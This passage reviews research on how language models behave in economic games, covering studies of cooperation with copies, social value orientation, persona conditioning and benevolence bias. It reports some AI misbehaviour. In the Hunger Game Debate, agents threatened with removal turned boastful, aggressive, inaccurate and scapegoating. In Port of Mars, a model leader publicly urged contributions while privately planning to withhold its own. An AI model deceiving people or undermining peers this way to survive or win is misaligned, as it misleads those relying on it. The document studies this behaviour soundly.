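In the first version, models told to be selfish gave about 3 points more to a supposed copy of themselves, as a self-interested player would if it expected the copy to make the same choice. GPT-4o gave less to a supposed copy when told to put the collective first. Long and Teplica suggest that models with this instruction may have become wary of defection. Some models wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

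Both findings are weaker in the second version. Long and Teplica write that the effects carried over and became slightly smaller, but the gains from the selfish instruction almost disappeared. When GPT-4o had the selfish instruction and Sonnet had only the rules, GPT-4o gave 2.2 points more to a supposed copy in the first version and 0.4 points less in the second.

In the second version, the wording also differed between the two conditions. The prompt for an unnamed partner described a game "against another AI" and mentioned an "opponent", while the prompt for a named partner described a game "with" that model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the name from that of the competitive language. Repeating the rules can also matter. In a few rounds of the first version, Sonnet 4's outputs treated the repeated rules as a hint, and one complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" that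 it described as increasingly emphasizing competition.

In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing copies, the reverse of its result in the two-player games. With the selfish instruction, Qwen gave more to its copies and Llama gave less. Telling a model that its rival is a copy can change its behaviour, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the instruction and the size of the group.

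### A score for similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this idea more precisely in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). The prompt told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the models then played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers collected ten answers at each level of similarity.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

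Whether a self-interested player should cooperate depends on what it takes the score to mean. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. If the score q is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If q is instead the chance that the other player copies the choice, and it defects otherwise, cooperating earns more when q is above 1/3, or about 33%. If the player thinks the other's choice is independent of its own, it should always defect.

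Kundu and colleagues found examples of all three approaches in the models' reasoning. Evidential decision theory is the philosophical view that one's own choice can count as evidence about another player's choice. The researchers cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour this view.

A difference maximiser never gains from cooperating in this game, because the players tie if they choose alike and the cooperator ends up behind if they choose differently. On the first reading of the score, a spiteful player with a lambda of 0.5 would cooperate only when the score is above 88%. Researchers could therefore measure a model's spite by the score at which it starts to cooperate, provided they first find out how the model interprets the score.

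The models' reasoning also suggests self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model label the reasons in each answer. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for every model in every setting, while maximising everyone's payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

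Some of the changes in behaviour had no such justification. Several models cooperated significantly less when the prompt reported how different the players were instead of how similar, though the two descriptions can carry the same information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. These models seem to have reacted to the topic of similarity as well as to what the score implied about the other player.

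### The threat of elimination

Describing the rival as a competitor for survival can have the opposite effect. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, groups of four or ten leading models from 2025 worked over several rounds on the same task, which was a search question with a correct answer, a research proposal or a short persuasive essay. The prompt told each agent that this was a zero-sum game with one winner, that it could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The researchers compared these debates with ones that had no such rules.

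Another model rated each answer from 0 to 4 on flattery, alarmist language, boasting and aggression towards peers. The researchers averaged the four ratings into a competition score. They also measured accuracy on the search questions and checked factual claims in the other tasks against search results. In some debates, a judge gave feedback on the quality of the ideas after every round. The table shows the results for groups of four.

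| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat | Threat with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, competition score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Essays, factual score (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Research proposals, competition score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals, factual score (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Search questions, competition score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search questions, accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

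The threat made the agents more boastful and aggressive and less accurate, mainly on the tasks without a correct answer. The judge's feedback lowered the competition scores but also halved accuracy on the search questions. In the groups of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive model and ChatGPT-4o the least, with GPT-5 among the more restrained.

This is weak evidence about payoffs. The agents earned no points, so they could not give any up to harm a peer, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to choosing (8, 3) over (10, 12). An agent could win only by persuading the evaluator, so boasting about its own proposal or criticising another served the goal in its prompt. The threat of removal and the announcement of a single winner came in the same prompt, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changed the agents' behaviour.

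The ratings count some ordinary debating as hostility. The definition of aggression includes presenting a peer's idea as incomplete, which is hard to avoid in a debate. The published example of alarmist language comes from an essay arguing for legalising the sale of cultured meat, and its urgent tone is aimed at readers, not at the other agents.

In another version, the agents voted on which proposal was worst, and the group eliminated its author. In the essay task, the rating for expressing a desire to win rose from 0.05 in the first round to 0.80 in the third. The rating for scapegoating, giving a peer a bad review to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 to 0.42. An agent that scapegoats a peer expects to gain by surviving, so it is not acting out of spite.

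After each debate, the researchers interviewed every agent twice, telling it once that it had won and once that it had lost. In the groups of four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 always accepted their punishment as losers, and Claude Opus 4 did so 98% of the time. In the groups of ten, where the researchers used a more detailed questionnaire, the same four models said at least 92% of the time that someone else deserved the punishment more. *The Hunger Game Debate* ranks models by kindness using the answers from the groups of ten. A ranking based on the groups of four could look very different.

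In the groups of four, winning Gemini, o3 and Grok agents never gave up their victory to spare the losers, while Claude Opus 4 agents did so 19% of the time. Claude's choice is the closest the experiment comes to a sacrifice for a rival, but the agents made it after the debate had ended, in answer to a question that suggested it.

### Earning points or beating the opponent

When a prompt tells a model to win, a competitive choice may show only that the model followed the instruction. The same is true of a selfish choice when the prompt tells the model to maximise its payoff. The menu from the start, with P at (10, 12), Q at (9, 9), R at (8, 3) and S at (9, 8), shows what each instruction leaves open.

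| Goal in the prompt | Options that achieve it | What the choice can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as many points as you can | P | A preference strong enough to override the instruction, if the model picks another option |
| Finish ahead of the other player | S or R | Whether the model would rather keep a point or widen its lead |
| Finish as far ahead as you can | R | Reluctance to harm the other player or lose points, if the model picks another option |
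| None | Any | The model's default behaviour |

A model with no preferences of its own could choose P under the first goal and R under the third. Choices that go against an instruction are the most informative. Choosing S after being told to earn as many points as possible would be strong evidence of a positional preference, if the model could work out that P earns more points. The second goal is also useful because S and R both achieve it, so the model has to decide which one it prefers.

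Words such as "compete" and "evaluation" are harder to interpret than an explicit goal, because the model has to infer what it should aim for. A model in a competition, or in an evaluation like the one in the points game, might reasonably assume that only the ranking counts. A prompt that states no goal is not neutral if it uses words like "opponent" and "points", which suggest a contest. Researchers could run the same menu with and without such words to measure how much of the competitive behaviour comes from them.

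The closest comparison of the two goals is in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), which tested models that are now obsolete. The researchers gave a model worked examples in which players maximised their own reward. They then told it to maximise "daxity", an invented word they defined as the player's reward minus its opponent's. They measured how often the model found the best response under this and other new objectives, and concluded that language models can pursue arbitrary goals. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would try to beat its opponent without being told to.

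*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gave models one of three sets of instructions for writing programs that played games for them. One told the model to focus on its own score and defend it, another encouraged cooperation, and the third allowed deception. All three told the model to maximise its final score, so none asked it to finish ahead of its rivals.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that gives recent models the same payoffs under both goals. The experiment would be cheap to run with the four-option menu. Researchers could address most of the problems above by shuffling the options, multiplying the payoffs by several factors, and first asking the model which outcome gives it the most points and which gives it the largest lead.

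## Do models told to be competitive play that way in every game?

A prompt can tell a model what to aim for in one game, or it can describe a character, such as a competitive person, and leave the model to work out how that person would play. The demographic personas that Cook and colleagues used hardly changed what most models gave away, but they did not include competitiveness. The studies below describe characters by how much they care about their own and other people's payoffs, so researchers can check whether a model plays the same character in different games.

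### Six questions about dividing points

Social value orientation is the weight a person puts on someone else's outcome compared with their own. The usual test for it is a set of six questions from *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011). Each question offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. In one question, the options run in steps from (100, 50) to (50, 100). In another, they run from (85, 85) to (85, 15), so a person can lower the other's payoff without lowering their own.

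The score is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

Angles above 57.15 degrees count as altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. The table shows how several kinds of player would score.

| Player | Average for itself | Average for the other | Angle | Category |
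|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the smallest gap | 82.2 | 74.7 | 37.5° | Prosocial |
| Inequality aversion, alpha 1, beta 0.6 | 83 | 73 | 34.9° | Prosocial |
| Own payoff only | 92.5 | 44.2 to 55.8 | −7.8° to 7.8° | Individualistic |
| Rank bonus of any size | 92.5 | 44.2 to 54.3 | −7.8° to 5.8° | Individualistic |
| Spite, lambda 0.3 | 92.5 | 44.2 | −7.8° | Individualistic |
| Spite, lambda 0.8, or difference maximiser | 90 | 38.3 | −16.3° | Competitive |

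The difference maximiser's answers average 90 points for itself and 38.3 for the other person, which gives arctan(−11.7/40), or −16.3 degrees, the lowest possible angle. The competitive band is therefore about 4 degrees wide, compared with about 34 for the individualistic band.

Only one of the six questions requires a player to give up points to widen its lead. Its options run from (85, 15) to (100, 50), so a player can give up 15 points to lower the other person's payoff by 35. A spiteful player moves away from (100, 50) once lambda is above about 0.41. Below that, it gets the same angle as a self-interested player who happens to choose (85, 15) in the question where a player can lower the other's payoff without losing points. A player with a rank bonus always counts as individualistic, because it can get ahead in five of the questions without giving up any points and cannot get ahead in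 the sixth at all. An individualistic angle therefore doesn't rule out a positional preference.

### What models choose without a persona

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the six questions to eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. They switched off the models' reasoning and used the probability each model assigned to each numbered option to calculate a distribution of angles for that model. The models chose for themselves in some runs and predicted a participant's choices in others. The researchers also reversed the order of the options.

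Every model's average angle fell between 8 and 37 degrees in all of these conditions. In the human sample that Saponara and colleagues used for comparison, the most common angles were 35 degrees (15% of people), 37 (14%) and 8 (9%). The first two match the angles of the prosocial players in the table. A self-interested player gets an angle of 8 if it gives the other person as much as possible whenever doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff.

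These angles are weak evidence that none of the eight models is competitive, because a program that picked options at random would score about 23 degrees, near the middle of the same range. Position bias could also produce a non-competitive angle. A program that always picked the first option would score about 30 degrees with the options in the order that Saponara and colleagues print, and about 15 with the order reversed. Reversing the order lowered the models' angles on average, as a bias towards the first option would. GPT-5.4's angle rose instead. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when it predicted someone else's choice instead of making its own.

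These angles predicted the models' play no better than the envy questionnaires did in the study by Ramamoorthy and colleagues. Saponara and colleagues found no link, on average, between a model's angle and how it played the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the pot grows each turn.

### Playing a character in the centipede game

On each turn of the centipede game, a player either passes or takes three quarters of the pot and ends the game. Player A can take 30 points and leave B 10. If A passes, B can take 60 and leave A 20. If B passes too, A can take 90 and leave B 30, and so on for six turns. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

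A player that expects its rival to take on the next turn does best to take now, whether it wants points or a lead. The two motives can lead to different choices when the player is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose A plans to take on its second turn if it gets one. If A cares only about its own payoff, it passes on its first turn when it thinks the chance that B takes next is below 86%. That threshold falls to 59% with a lambda of 0.5, and to 40% for a difference maximiser. A competitive player should therefore take earlier than a self-interested one with the same expectations.

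Without a persona, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen model chose to take on almost every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version that ends in equal shares. Saponara and colleagues then gave each model 56 different sets of slider answers from people in an earlier experiment. In the prompt, they also stated the angle and category that resulted from those answers and told the model that it "must act accordingly during other tasks".

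The higher (more prosocial) the angle in the prompt, the less often the models took, except on the last turn of the version where a final pass leaves both players with nothing. Taking is the kinder choice there, and the prosocial characters took slightly more often, so the models were evidently not just associating the word "prosocial" with passing.

The personas also brought the models closer to people. In the version with equal shares, the average difference between a model's chance of taking and the human figure fell from 0.46 to 0.28. In the other version it fell from 0.32 to 0.24, but tossing a coin at every turn would still have matched the human results better than all but two of the models did. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the version with equal shares, although it passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time.

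We can learn little from these results about competitive characters in particular. Saponara and colleagues related angles to choices using a smooth curve that either rises throughout or falls throughout. Such a curve cannot show whether the models played competitive characters, those below −12.04 degrees, differently from individualistic ones. Separate results for the two groups would show this if the human sample included enough competitive people.

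### A competitive character on Mars

An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), did include a character labelled competitive. It had five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now outdated 2024 model, play a board game called Port of Mars. The players live in a settlement whose health falls by 25 points a round. Each player gets 10 coins a round and can spend them on the settlement's health, where each coin restores one point, or on resources that earn the player points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses everything. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn points at the settlement's expense.

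The researchers gave the five players angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees and explained what the angles mean. The settlement needs an average of 5 coins from each player every round to stay level. The competitive player, at −15 degrees, paid about 3 and finished with an average of 10 points, while the altruistic player, at 60 degrees, paid about 7 and finished with 4. When dirty cards were available, the competitive player used them 60% of the time and the altruistic player 20%.

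As in the usual public goods game, a player who wants to earn more and a player who wants to beat the others would both spend little. The prompt told all five players that their job was "to earn more points than the other players", so even the altruistic character had a competitive goal. That character's low score shows that its persona outweighed the goal to some extent.

A spiteful player that has fallen behind has a reason to let the settlement collapse, because collapse sets everyone's points to zero. A player with 4 points whose rivals average 8 prefers collapse at any lambda above 0.5, much as a spiteful responder refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game. The competitive character usually led, so it had no such reason. Testing this would require a competitive character that starts well behind.

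Slumbers and colleagues also made one player the leader in some games. When the competitive character led, it urged the others to spend on the settlement while planning to spend little itself. In one game it told the group, "Remember, the Port's health comes first", but wrote in its private plan that it would put its own goals first that round. The settlement survived more often under leaders with low angles than under leaders with high ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that an altruistic leader already gives nearly all it can, so making it the leader adds little.

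In another set of games, the lowest angle was −30 degrees. Groups in this set did worse on every measure, and their average scores were often lower because the settlement collapsed more often. No set of answers on the slider gives −30 degrees, so the model had to infer from the label and the number how such a player would behave.

### Telling models to want inequality

Abels and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to give models preferences and then measure them. They used their Preference-Behavior Model to analyse how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played. It combines a utility formula for what a player wants with a description of the mistakes and habits that can make its choices differ from those preferences.

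The formula has four weights:

U = w × [(1 − g) × x + g × y] − q × |x − y| + v × E

Here x is the model's payoff and y is the partner's. E is an effect on the environment, reported separately from the payoffs. The weight on money is w, and g is the share of w placed on the partner's payoff. The weight on equality is q, which penalises any gap between the payoffs when positive and rewards it when negative. The weight on the environment is v, and w, v and the absolute value of q must add up to 1.

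Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas to cover combinations of these weights, and eight of them favored inequality. One described a player who cares about its own payoff and wants "greater inequality", which corresponds to a w of 0.5, a g of 0 and a q of −0.5. When this player is ahead, the formula reduces to x − 0.5y, the same as for a spiteful player with a lambda of 0.5. When it is behind, its own payoff cancels out, leaving 0.5y, so the player cares only about making its partner richer.

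Such a player would choose R, at (8, 3), from the menu of P, Q, R and S, as a spiteful player does. But if P paid (10, 16) instead of (10, 12), it would choose P because that option has the largest gap, and so finish 6 points behind, which a player trying to beat its rival would not do. These personas therefore test whether models will pursue unequal payoffs, which overlaps with competitiveness only when the model is ahead.

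### Separating a preference from a mistake

A player that fails to look ahead can seem indifferent to its partner. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's previous move. Contributing one more token costs the player 0.4 now, but the partner then contributes one more token in the next round, which earns the player 0.8. A self-interested player that plans ahead therefore contributes in every round but the last, while a short-sighted one never contributes.

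Abels and colleagues use the utility formula to calculate the value of each possible contribution, both for a player that plans to the end of the game and for one that considers only the current round. They turn these values into probabilities as Cook and colleagues did for players in the dictator game. One parameter sets how strongly the model favours the better options, and four more account for short-sightedness, discounting, repetition and lapses.

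The researchers then search for the combinations of preferences and habits that make the observed choices most likely. They vary the number of rounds, the players' starting gap and the returns, which helps tell the explanations apart. For example, a low contribution in a one-round game can't come from failing to plan ahead, and a model that gives different answers to the same scenario is probably choosing imprecisely. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating everything together doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and their method assumes that models mostly do what serves their preferences.

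The models played two other games besides the public goods game. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can run out, and each unit of effort pays less as total effort rises. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each game, and again from the 15 sets of one-shot choice questions.

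### How closely the choices followed the personas

The table compares the weights that the personas called for with the average weights that Abels and colleagues recovered.

| Weight | Intended | In the games | In the choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, when the only goal is inequality | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Equality, when inequality has half the weight | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
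| Equality, when the only goal is equality | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Partner's share of the money weight, selfish personas | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Partner's share of the money weight, selfless personas | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Money, when nothing else matters | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

Models told to want only inequality pursued it almost perfectly, which probably means they widened the gap even when they were behind. In some scenarios the model started 30 tokens behind, and the best way to increase inequality in the public goods game was then usually to give everything to the project. A model that kept its tokens to catch up would have looked self-interested and moved the estimate away from −1. The models seem to have followed the instruction literally instead of treating it as an instruction to come first.

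When a persona paired inequality with another goal, the weight on inequality recovered from the model's choices fell to about half of what the persona specified. The averages combine different personas, including one that sought both inequality and high payoffs for both players, so they don't show which combinations caused the shortfall. Models may drop the more unusual goal when two goals conflict, or the other goal may explain many of the same choices.

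How closely the models followed a persona also depended on the game. When given the same instruction to care only about the environment, they had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. So a persona that makes a model competitive in one game may not make it equally competitive in another.

Without a persona, the three models had an equality weight near zero and earned more for themselves in the games than the choice questions predicted. Abels and colleagues checked the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, and found the same difference for every model in every game. So short-sightedness can't explain why the models looked so much more generous in the questions.

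### What predicted play in another game

Abels and colleagues tested whether the estimates held across games by using the weights and habits fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. For comparison, they used an imaginary player that had exactly the persona's preferences and almost never made a mistake.

In most cases the transferred estimates predicted the model's choice more often than this ideal player did, and they always gave a higher probability to the choices the model made. They were not more accurate at predicting Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma, or Muse's play in the public goods game from its common-pool play. For all three models, estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games.

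A persona's equality weight in one game usually tracked its weight in another game more closely than it tracked the weight the researchers had intended. A model that fell short of the persona in one game tended to fall short in the same way in the next. This suggests that the models interpreted the prompt consistently, which a single slider score can't show. The choice questions generally predicted play less well, especially for the weights on money and the environment.

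Each persona had only one wording and each game only one description. Ye and colleagues found that the format of a persona could change cooperation a great deal, so rewording the 24 personas might have produced quite different weights. The partners also followed scripted rules that were disclosed, so the games left out the situation where rivalry matters most, in which each player must guess what the other will do.

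### Characters that models cannot play

Three models can follow an instruction to increase inequality almost perfectly, so it is surprising that others seem unable to play an unkind person. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions instead of games. They selected 406 questions about values from four sources, including the World Values Survey, and had models answer as people with given backgrounds. They ordered the possible answers to each question from least to most benevolent and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents.

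Li and colleagues use a win rate as one of their measures. A model scores 1 when its answer is more benevolent than a person's, 0.5 when the answers tie and 0 when the person's is more benevolent, so an average of 0.5 means neither is more benevolent overall. The average was 0.527, a small bias towards benevolence. The bias was largest for harm aversion (0.569) and giving the socially approved answer (0.565). It was smaller for prosociality and optimism about fairness, the two categories closest to what economic games measure. They write that they tested 18 models, but their results table lists 23.

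Li and colleagues then rewrote the personas of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1 mini) to make them antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm. The models' answers became less optimistic about fairness and less charitable about other people's motives. But none of the three models fell below the human average on social approval, prosociality or harm aversion. Qwen's overall win rate fell but stayed above 0.5 on all four sets of questions. The researchers conclude that aligned models have lost some of their ability to imitate less benevolent people.

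One of their own figures complicates this conclusion. With ordinary personas, DeepSeek V4 Flash has a win rate of 0.480 for prosociality, slightly below the human average. If the two results come from the same set-up, the malicious persona must have made its answers kinder. A model might do that because it resists playing an obviously nasty persona, more than because it can't imagine one.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why inequality-seeking personas worked and malicious ones did not. Abels and colleagues described an outcome that the model could calculate, and in their games it only had to answer with a number. To answer a survey question about harming people, the model has to endorse an attitude in words, which safety training discourages more directly than keeping tokens in a game. The studies also measured success differently, as one compared a recovered weight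 with an instruction and the other compared a win rate with the average person. Neither study gave the same model both tests, so a model might play a ruthless negotiator well and still make that negotiator's opinions too kind.

### Where the default generosity comes from

Post-training is the most likely source of some of the benevolence. Li and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same size that had also been trained to follow instructions. Benevolence was higher after instruction training at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion, but slightly lower at 3 billion. Teo's study of public goods games found that post-training raised opening contributions, which is consistent with the survey results. Both comparisons used Qwen 2.5, which is from 2024, and other developers'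 training may have different effects.

It is less clear what post-training changes. It might give a model a lasting concern for other people's payoffs, or teach it which answers people approve of. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Li and colleagues found that the bias was strongest where approval and safety were at stake. In the experiments by Abels and colleagues, models with no persona weighed their partner's payoff as much as their own in one-shot questions about dividing money, but mostly ignored it in games. The one-shot questions resemble questions about values, while the games resemble problems to solve. A lasting concern for others should have appeared in both.

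The benevolence bias also shrank in GLM-5, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V4 Flash when Li and colleagues switched on their reasoning modes, though most of the categories kept a small positive bias. Li and Shirado had likewise found that reasoning models contributed less to a common project. Perhaps models start with the generous answer and are less likely to keep it once they work through the payoffs. Both results show a move towards the human average or self-interest rather than competitiveness, since neither shows a model giving up earnings to finish ahead of its rivals.

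Li and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the bias, which shows how far the default answer seeps into a persona. They ask each question twice, once with the persona and once with a neutral instruction, and compute

corrected probability ∝ probability with the persona / (probability with the neutral instruction)^c

where c sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a persona leads the model to give the kind answer 60% of the time, but the model gives that answer 80% of the time with no persona. With c at 0.5, the corrected chance of the kind answer is about 43%, so the persona itself pushes the model away from kindness even though its raw answers look kind. For Qwen3 32B, a c of about 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average, and a c of 1 pushed several below it.

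The same correction could be useful in payoff menus. If a model chooses an equal split 95% of the time by default and 60% of the time with a competitive persona, the persona may have changed its behaviour a great deal. The researcher would have to measure the default in the same game, because it can differ between tasks, as it did for the models that Abels and colleagues tested.
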